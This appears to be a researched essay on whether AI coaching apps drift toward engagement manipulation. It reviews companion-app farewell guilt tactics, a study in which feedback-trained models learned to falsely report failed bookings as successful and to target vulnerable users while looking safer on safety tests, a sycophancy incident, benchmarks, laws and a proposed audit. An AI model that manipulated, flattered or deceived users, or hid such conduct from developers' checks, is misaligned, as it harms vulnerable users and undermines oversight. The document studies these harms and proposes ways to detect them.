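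In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies to farewells were manipulative. The share was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.ai and 13.5 per cent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, had none, and including it lowers the overall share to 31 per cent. The study's summary describes the sample as 1,200 real farewells, but the 37.4 per cent figure covers only the 1,000 from the other five apps, and no human user wrote any of them.

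These results show that the tactics are common in companion apps, but not how they arose. Someone may have designed them, or training for engagement may have favoured them. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might also produce "You're leaving already?" without any commercial pressure. The differences between apps don't closely match their business models either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, which should reward long sessions most, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five.

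De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied neutrally or with one of five tactics from the audit, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

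| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

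All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which led people to send about 14 times more messages than the control group. That ratio overstates the effect because the control group sent almost no messages. People stayed a little over a minute longer.

Some of the gain would also come from any unfinished remark, because a person who hears that there is one more thing will naturally ask what it is, while "take care" needs no reply. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to after 15 minutes, not because they had decided to leave. Some may have been happy to go on talking. But in about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

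De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people stayed mainly because hints of something more made them curious, or because the more forceful tactics made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain it. As in the Leon trial, this conclusion comes from a mediation analysis, so it rests partly on correlations between what people reported feeling and what they did. The conversations broadly support it. Everyone who carried on after the hint showed curiosity, and almost a third of those who carried on after the arm-grabbing message reacted with hostility or discomfort. Many others were polite, including one person who replied "You take care of yourself too" to a chatbot that said it was afraid of being left alone.

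The lack of guilt may not carry over to coaching, because these people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, whereas Ruth may have made promises to her AI coach for months. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, but that is weak evidence for how it would work after half a year.

### Learning to manipulate from feedback

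The farewell study shows what companion apps do, but the drift argument also depends on evidence that optimisation can produce manipulation nobody asked for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a small language model to win a thumbs up from simulated users, played by other language models, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking a ticket.

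The original model behaved well in most settings. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because people gave bad ratings when they heard about errors. In the therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted to hear that these were fine.

The researchers then made the test more realistic by letting only some users reward bad advice. The model received a short background describing each user as either gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, or as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while advising everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

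Safeguards helped less than the researchers had expected. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

If Ruth gives a thumbs up whenever her coach agrees that she is too tired to walk, a coach that learns from her ratings could start saying so more often. Williams and colleagues showed that this kind of drift is possible, but they chose settings where they expected problems and used simulated users, who are more predictable than people. Their results don't show how often it happens in products.

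Something similar has since happened in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly because the flattery was obvious. A subtler change, or one that affected only a few users, could have lasted longer.

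AI flattery can weaken accountability. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes research by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than human answers did. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and more convinced they were right. They also trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again. An AI coach with this habit would not lose users by excusing their behaviour, as the drift argument predicts.

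*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in real conversations, using 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have drawn more of it from the chatbot. These users are also extreme cases, so the logs can't show what a typical person experiences.

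### Reasons to doubt the drift

Developers can avoid manipulative farewells. None appeared in 200 attempts with Flourish, so its true rate was probably below 2 per cent. But Flourish differed from the other apps in several ways. It was built for wellbeing, it sold no premium extras at the time, and its maker was a public benefit corporation, which has a social purpose written into its legal form. Most AI coaches share its purpose but are sold more like Replika. One app isn't enough to show whether an app's purpose or the way it is sold matters more.

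Another reply is that manipulation drives customers away. In the quitting experiment, people who read that the chatbot had grabbed the user's arm or said it needed the user were much more likely to say they would leave. If people do leave, a company that tracks retention over months, not just session length, should learn to avoid these tactics.

Unfortunately, this protects people mainly from clumsy manipulation. Hinting that there was more to say kept people longest and did not raise their intention to quit. Companies that optimised for long-term retention would therefore drop the arm-grabbing and keep the hint. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that the hint holds people less well when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. This is a good reason to tell users about such tactics, though they still have to recognise them.

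A developer could also change what the software learns from. With the two Sunday messages, a coach rewarded for walks would eventually send the plain question more often. Sources disagree about whether Sweetch's notifications learned from action or from engagement, and the difference matters more than most of what companies publish about their coaches. Rewarding behaviour is slow, as the 3,500 users per message suggest, and it doesn't rule out manipulation. If guilt appeals got people walking, the coach would learn to use them. The appeals would then serve Ruth's goal, but she still wouldn't have agreed to them, and they would still fail if the coach disclosed them.

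The more thorough solution is to pay the company for outcomes. If an insurer paid a fixed sum when Ruth had kept up her walks for six months, the company would have no reason to hold on to her afterwards. But it would have a reason to recruit people who would succeed anyway and to choose easy outcomes. If an insurer paid for the small fall in HbA1c that counted as success in the diabetes trial, for example, the company would probably earn a good deal from people it hadn't helped. It might also neglect people who were struggling badly and most needed a coach, since they would be unlikely to bring in any money. Outcome payments seem better than payment for use, but somebody would have to choose the outcome carefully.

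### What the law covers

The law could also limit the drift, but as of late 2026 it mostly deals with deception, severe harm and children.

California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026 under SB 243. The law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. The law does not prohibit a chatbot from pleading with an adult to stay. An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the legislature dropped both rules.

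It is unclear whether an AI coach counts as a companion chatbot. The law covers systems that converse in natural language, respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that a system can qualify without being designed for companionship. Sweetch's notifications almost certainly fall outside the definition, but a cartoon bee that remembers last week's conversation might fall within it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which products the law covers.

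A second California law, signed in September 2026, goes much further for under-18s, with most of its duties beginning in July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, claiming to have emotions or giving excessive praise. Push notifications must be off by default, and so must the use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions. By default, a child can use the chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone.

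These rules would stop most guilt appeals to children, but they would also stop some ordinary accountability. If a 15-year-old's AI running coach counts as a companion chatbot, it can't message her about a missed run by default, and it may not be able to recall what she promised last week. A parent could turn both features on, so the law relies on the parent's consent instead of the child's. That seems a reasonable compromise for children, but it shows how hard it is to write a rule that prevents manipulation and still allows pressure that users want.

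Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban might apply to a chatbot that talked someone into self-harm, but probably not to an AI coach that wasted a few minutes of Ruth's evening or got her to pay for another month.

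The European Commission proposed a broader ban in November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the EU's current rules on manipulative interfaces, in the Digital Services Act, apply only to online platforms and leave out practices that other consumer and data-protection laws cover. The proposal would forbid every business that sells to consumers online from running an interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate them, and the Commission could fine some offenders up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The ban could well cover an AI coach, whatever its business model. But the proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so late 2027 at the earliest.

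Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the proposal would also give users an off switch for addictive features. This would help with streaks, if they count as addictive, but Ruth would have to find the switch and want to use it when the streak is hardest for her to give up. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, similarly complains that the proposal as a whole leaves too much of the work to users. It would be better for an AI coach to keep such features off until the user asks for them, which would also make clear whether she had agreed to them.

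### Coaches now on sale

None of these studies shows that an AI coach manipulates its users. De Freitas and colleagues tested companions, Williams and colleagues tested simulated users, and Moore and colleagues studied people apparently harmed by chatbots. There are good reasons to expect coaches to differ. A companion app's product is the conversation, and the user may want a longer one. Coaching serves a goal outside the conversation, so Ruth can notice if she is talking more and walking less. She may also never say goodbye to her coach, because she opens the app for two minutes and then closes it. With a coach, the comparable moments are when she stops replying, meets her goal or tries to cancel.

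Google's health coach, one of the most prominent AI coaches on the market, runs on the company's Gemini language model and is available by subscription to people who wear its Fitbit Air band. Stinson (2026), in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*, reports that reviewers found its advice unreliable and sometimes contradictory, and that one user objected to "long walls of text" that were obvious or out of date. Google released an update in October 2026 to fix problems with the coach's memory, customisation and communication, but some users remained dissatisfied.

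These complaints suggest a coach that is too easy to ignore, which is nearly the opposite of engagement manipulation. But they are poor evidence either way, because annoyed users are more likely to post and people often don't notice manipulation that works. Stinson's article also isn't an audit, and it doesn't cover how the coach responds when a subscriber stops answering or wants to leave.

The drift argument also applies when subscribers ignore a coach. Google can win them back by giving shorter and better advice, or by making the coach more insistent. Either would probably increase use, so Google's usage figures alone wouldn't show which it had done.

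## How to measure whether a coach serves the goal or the app

Usage figures can't show whether an AI coach is working, because people may need a good coach less over time. Suppose Ruth and Amir both open their coaching app every day in January and once a fortnight in April. Ruth uses it in January to work out when to walk and how far, and by April she walks four times a week out of habit, but Amir gives up walking in February.

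### Effective engagement

*Understanding and Promoting Effective Engagement With Digital Behavior Change Interventions* (Yardley, Spring and colleagues, 2016) proposes "effective engagement" as a better aim than getting people to use a programme more. Effective engagement means enough engagement to achieve the programme's intended outcomes. The paper distinguishes engaging with the technology, such as opening an app, from engaging with the change in behaviour, such as going for walks. Continued use can be as ambiguous as stopping, because someone who keeps using a programme may be benefiting from it or may have come to depend on its guidance.

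A single in-depth session may be enough for some people to start a new habit, while others need brief prompts for a long time, according to *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change in Health*, a set of recommendations from an international workshop. Ruth might need one afternoon's help to fit walks around her job, whereas someone who takes medicine every evening might want a reminder for years. So steady use is not in itself a bad sign. *Engaging Users in the Behavior Change Process With Digitalized Motivational Interviewing* notes that time spent in an app can also rise because the app is hard to use.

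Users who engage more with an app often do better, as they did with Sweetch, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. According to *The recent history and near future of digital health*, a review of progress up to 2024, researchers still know little about how much engagement is best.

By this definition, a company can't call its users' engagement effective until it has measured their progress toward their goals. That requirement is useful, but it doesn't rule out engagement manipulation, since guilt appeals that got Ruth walking would count as effective. The definition also doesn't account for the time a coach takes, so a coach that takes two minutes of her week and one that takes two hours are equally effective if she walks four times with either.

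The measurement method matters more for accountability than for most subjects. Yardley and colleagues compare interviews, questionnaires, repeated surveys during the day, usage logs and phone sensors, and warn that repeated surveys can themselves become an intervention. If Ruth has to report to researchers every evening, she is answerable to them as well as to the coach. A phone's step counter avoids most of this problem, but it can miss walks, and the researchers have to protect the data.

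### What 92 trials could not compare

A large review of mental health apps shows that researchers are far from measuring engagement consistently. *A meta-analysis of persuasive design, engagement, and efficacy in 92 RCTs* (Valentine, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials with nearly 17,000 participants. On average, the apps improved symptoms by 0.43 standard deviations more than the control conditions did. The figure was 0.41 for apps with human support and 0.44 for apps without it, although this comparison between trials has the same weaknesses as the comparisons in earlier reviews.

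The reviewers found 119 relevant trials, including 27 that they couldn't pool. Only 90 of the 119 reported any data on engagement, and they used 25 measures, including minutes per day, number of logins, modules completed and messages sent to a coach. The most common measure, the share of participants who completed the programme, was available for just 17 trials and ranged from 8 to 100 per cent. Valentine and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet say how much people engage with mental health apps overall.

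In those 17 trials, completion had no significant relationship with how well the app worked, but use may still matter. With only 17 trials, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.48 to reach statistical significance. The trials also tested different apps on different people. If everyone finished a weak programme and half the users abandoned a strong one, the comparison could hide the benefit of completing either.

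Valentine and colleagues also examined persuasive design, meaning features intended to motivate people and change their behaviour. They used a list of 28, including reminders, praise, rewards, competition with other users and, less obviously, signs of expertise. The apps had between one and 12 of these features, most often five. Apps with more features did not work significantly better. Each extra feature was associated with a change of 0.01 standard deviations in the app's effect (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.05).

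That result is weaker than it looks. The interval is wide enough that five extra features could raise or lower the effect by at least 0.2, almost half the average benefit. Counting features also gives a well-timed reminder the same weight as an irritating one. And because none of the trials had identified their features, the reviewers had to infer them from published descriptions.

The number of features had no clear relationship with completion either. The article gives the correlation as 0.21 in its text but apparently as −0.12 in a table, and neither figure is statistically significant. One earlier review found that people stuck to online health programmes better when these had certain persuasive features, while another found lower completion in apps with more persuasive features. The general evidence is too mixed to justify a company's use of streaks or rewards, so the company has to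 show that they help its own users.

A list of features is not enough to tell whether a coach serves the user's goal or the app. Six of the apps limited how much people could use them. After users completed three levels, one of these apps showed a screen telling them to stop for the day. Valentine and colleagues classify this as a persuasive feature, because restricting access can make an app seem more desirable. The screen may free people to get on with their day, or it may make them keener to return tomorrow. Finding out which requires data on the users.

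### Scoring single replies

Another approach is to score what a chatbot writes. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, or standard test, for harmful social behaviour in language models. They began with three principles, developed with psychologists and safety staff at AI companies: a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with other people, and not prolong use beyond what helps the user.

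The benchmark has 969 opening messages to a chatbot. Of these, 322 come unchanged from a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The other 647 are versions that language models rewrote to make bad behaviour more likely. For each message, the researchers listed the requirements a reply might violate, such as not flattering the user or not claiming to have feelings, for a total of 3,147 checks. Each of 26 models replied once to every message, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the replies.

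Grok 4.7, from xAI, had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8 per cent of checks. The rate was 19.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 28.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 3, which xAI had released only 19 months before Grok 4.7, had the highest rate, at 67.3 per cent. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour quickly if they try. More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce it, because the one model tested with different amounts of thinking time scored about the same each time.

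These percentages are mainly useful for comparing models. They don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that had already made older models misbehave. A developer choosing a model for an AI coach might look especially at deference, which means going along with users even when they are wrong. A deferential coach would probably accept Ruth's claim that one short walk was as good as four.

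### When "report back" counts against a coach

The benchmark is less suited to judging whether a coach holds people to their goals or keeps them using the app. It counts a reply as containing an engagement hook if the reply prolongs the conversation, invites the user back or builds emotional dependence when the user hasn't asked for this. The examples in the judge's instructions include cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and "Give it a shot and report back!"

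An accountability partner asks someone to try something and report back. Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that she wants to walk more, and it replies, "Try Tuesday and Thursday this week, then tell me on Sunday how it went." A judge who followed the examples could mark this as a hook. A chatbot that listed ten tips and wished her luck would pass, although it would be a worse coach. Training a coach to score well on this requirement might therefore remove the accountability along with the manipulation.

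Huang and colleagues' instructions exempt a chatbot if the user explicitly asked for a chatty friend, a companion or someone always available, and an informed adult may override any default requirement. The listed exceptions don't mention coaches, but a chatbot should also qualify if the user asked it to check up on her.

However, the judge may never see the request. Ruth might agree to Sunday check-ins when she signs up, weeks before the message that the judge reads. The researchers also tested the models without a system prompt, the instructions a developer would use to make a model act as a coach. The scores therefore describe the underlying models, and a coach built on one of them could behave much better or much worse.

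Automated judges also identify hooks inconsistently. In a check of 20 replies, two human annotators agreed on whether a reply contained a hook in 95 per cent of cases. The main judge agreed with the humans in 82.5 per cent of comparisons, but another model, GPT-5.4, agreed in only 57.5 per cent. When the researchers reworded users' messages without changing the meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons (38.9 per cent), the highest rate for any requirement. Those comparisons came from two original messages, and some verdicts may have changed because a model happened to write a different reply. Still, a small difference between two models' hook scores is very weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

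A version for coaches could show the judge what the user had agreed to. To test the judge, researchers could put the same message, "Tell me on Sunday how it went", into two conversations. In one, Ruth has asked the coach to hold her to four walks a week. In the other, Amir has asked only how long it takes to walk to the station. A good judge would flag the message to Amir but not the one to Ruth. If it flagged both or neither, researchers couldn't use its scores to tell whether a coach was applying pressure that people wanted.

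Scoring single replies misses much of what an AI coach does, even if the judge is good. The design code covers excessive notifications and support for users' time limits, but the benchmark doesn't test either. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations, where Grok 4.7 again did best, violating 20.1 per cent of checks. None of these conversations had more than five turns, but Ruth may hear from her coach for months.

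Like EUDAIMONIA, the earlier benchmarks DarkBench and HumaneBench don't measure whether anybody reached a goal. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, report that manipulative patterns appeared in roughly half of DarkBench conversations across 14 models. That figure can't be compared with EUDAIMONIA's, because the benchmarks use different prompts and measure different things. According to Huang and colleagues, both earlier benchmarks set out principles for how chatbots should behave, but neither uses real people's messages to an AI. HumaneBench also only partly covers flattery and human-like behaviour.

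Researchers need to watch what users do, not just ask them whether a coach manipulates them, because people can resist manipulation without reporting it and fall for it without noticing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of manipulative tactics. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent, yet people who saw these warnings did not report significantly more awareness of manipulation.

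### Liking and wanting over four weeks

The best model for studying users over time is a trial of AI companionship from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people can come to want an AI more while liking it less, which psychologists consider a possible sign of dependence.

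The researchers made five versions of one language model using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal, or subtracted to make it colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and a topic, either personal matters or political questions. Participants talked to their AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

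The researchers measured liking by asking people after each conversation to rate from 0 to 100 how likeable and engaging they found the AI. They measured wanting by asking people every Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, this lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the others more. The gap in wanting grew instead. Over the month, sadness at the end of the week averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose faster. People who used these versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They didn't find them more helpful, and the researchers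 found no benefit to their emotional or social health.

A moderately warm version appealed to users more than the most relationship-seeking one and also made them the most attached. A company that adjusted its coach's warmth to please users would therefore avoid the extreme but might settle close to the level that creates the most attachment.

Some of the rise in wanting may be harmless. Most of it came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the AI, and it is normal to feel a little sad when something ends. The researchers also paid people to have the conversations, so the trial doesn't show how much anyone would have used the AI by choice.

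Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell. Both rose for 45.2 per cent, both fell for 18.1 per cent, and liking rose while wanting fell for 13.8 per cent. The remaining 23.0 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. The number falls to 11 if the relationship-seeking version is used for personal conversations and the relationship-avoiding one for political conversations. But "dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because the sorting uses only the direction of each trend. A person whose ratings barely moved could be grouped with someone who had become distressed.

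Researchers could ask people with an AI coach the same questions, after each check-in and at the end of each week. They would also need to measure progress.

| | Liking, week 1 to week 8 | Wanting, week 1 to week 8 | Walks a week, week 1 to week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70 to 60 | 30 to 40 | 1 to 4 |
| Amir | 70 to 60 | 30 to 40 | 2 to 2 |

Ruth and Amir would both count as showing signs of dependency. But Ruth may be tired of the Sunday question and still know that it gets her out of the house. Few people enjoy explaining why they missed a walk, so it is less worrying when someone starts to like a coach less than when they start to like a companion less. Amir increasingly wants his coach even though he likes it less and it hasn't helped him walk more, which is a much better reason to suspect that it is serving the app.

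The question about wanting should also change. Feeling sad that the conversations are over is a sign of attachment, which may have little to do with walking. Researchers could ask people separately how much they would miss talking to the coach and how much they would struggle to keep walking without it. They can test the second answer by taking the coach away and seeing whether people keep walking.

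### A proposed test for coaches

A fuller test of an AI coach could measure how much progress users make per contact, whether they persist after the coach is withdrawn at random, how the coach responds when asked to stop, and how vulnerable users fare. This test is a proposal, not an established method, and the numbers in the example are invented.

Suppose 600 people want to walk four times a week. Researchers randomly assign 200 of them to Coach A, 200 to Coach B and 200 to no coach. After 12 weeks, 120 people in each coached group are on track, compared with 70 in the group without a coach. By the usual measure of success, the two coaches are equally good.

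| | Coach A | Coach B |
|---|---|---|
| On track after 12 weeks | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Messages to each user per week | 2 | 6 |
| Messages per extra person on track | 96 | 288 |
| Still on track eight weeks later, with the coach | 52 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| **Still on track eight weeks later, without the coach** | **50 of 60** | **30 of 60** |

**Progress per contact.** Each coach got 50 more people on track than would have managed without one. Coach A sent 4,800 messages in 12 weeks, or 96 per extra person, while Coach B sent 14,400, or 288 per extra person. Coach B's additional messages brought people back to the app but didn't get any more of them walking.

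Researchers need the comparison with people who have no coach, because otherwise each coach would get credit for the 70 who would have succeeded anyway. They should also report the total benefit, since a coach that hardly does anything can still score well on messages per success. A coach that sent each user one message and got five extra people on track would need only 40 messages per success, but it would help a tenth as many people as Coach A. Researchers should separately count conversations that users start, because Ruth's question about sore knees is not a nudge from the company.

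The researchers test whether people stay on track after losing their coach. After 12 weeks, they randomly choose 60 of the 120 people on track with each coach to lose it for eight weeks, while the other 60 keep it. Random choice keeps the two groups comparable.

Without the coach, 50 of Coach A's 60 users stay on track (83 per cent), compared with 30 of Coach B's (50 per cent). The difference is 33 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 18 to 49). Some people lapse even with a coach, so the researchers also compare each group with users who kept the same coach. By that comparison, losing the coach makes two of Coach A's users lapse and 22 of Coach B's. Because the groups are small, Coach A's result is compatible with a true loss of up to about 16 percentage points.

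A company that looked only at usage would probably prefer Coach B, because its users hear from it three times as often and can't do as well without it.

This measure detects dependence, which isn't always a sign of manipulation. Users may depend on Coach B for a good reason, as people depend on glasses. Perhaps it rearranges walks around their changing shifts, and they will need that help for as long as they work shifts. But if another coach gets as many people walking and leaves most of them able to carry on alone, Coach B's maker should have to explain why its users can't.

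Participants should agree at the start that their coach may pause at an unannounced time, and they should be able to get it back if they are struggling badly. Their phones should keep counting steps, but researchers should avoid calls and surveys during the eight weeks so that participants have nobody else to answer to. The researchers should also withdraw the coach from half of the 80 people who were not on track. If they studied only the successes, a coach could score well by succeeding only with people who were likely to persist anyway.

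**Response to a request to stop.** Auditors could open test accounts, use each coach for a few weeks, and then ask to skip tonight's walk, pause for two weeks, end the check-ins because the goal has been met, or cancel altogether. A coach may reasonably resist the first request, because Ruth hired it to do that. It should accept the others at once, unless the user chose in advance to make leaving harder until a certain date.

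The auditors would count how many times they had to repeat themselves, how many messages arrived afterwards, and how many replies used guilt or hinted that there was more to say. The study of companion apps' farewells used a similar method on single goodbyes. The auditors should also leave some accounts inactive for 30 days and count the notifications, which would cover part of what EUDAIMONIA leaves out. If a user had agreed to a weekly check-in, four messages and a question about whether to continue would be fair, but twenty messages would not.

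**Results for vulnerable users.** Good average results can hide harm to a few people. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model manipulated only the vulnerable 2 per cent of users. If a coach targeted 2 per cent of its users, an auditor who sampled *n* users at random would have a 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup> chance of including at least one targeted user. A 95 per cent chance would require a sample of about 149 users.

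An auditor can include a targeted user and still miss the manipulation. If the coach manipulated its targets in only one conversation in ten, and the auditor read one conversation from each user, the auditor would need about 1,500 users for the same chance of reading a manipulative exchange, and would still have to recognise it as manipulative.

Manipulation would be even harder to detect from average results. If everyone walked three times a week until the coach's manipulation stopped the targeted 2 per cent from walking at all, the average would fall only from 3.00 to 2.94. If the number of walks varied between people as much as in the earlier example of two Sunday messages, researchers would need nearly 10,000 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting that fall.

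It would be more efficient to recruit vulnerable people deliberately. Researchers could include enough lonely or depressed people to report results for them separately, including how they fare when the coach is withdrawn. A diet coach would need a separate check for people with a history of eating disorders, because helping them reach the goal they set could harm them.

Auditors could also create pairs of test accounts that differ in one detail. For example, both users might ask to end their check-ins, but only one would have mentioned living alone and finding it hard to say no. If the coach let the first user go and regularly pleaded with the second, they would have strong evidence of targeting without having to find a real victim.
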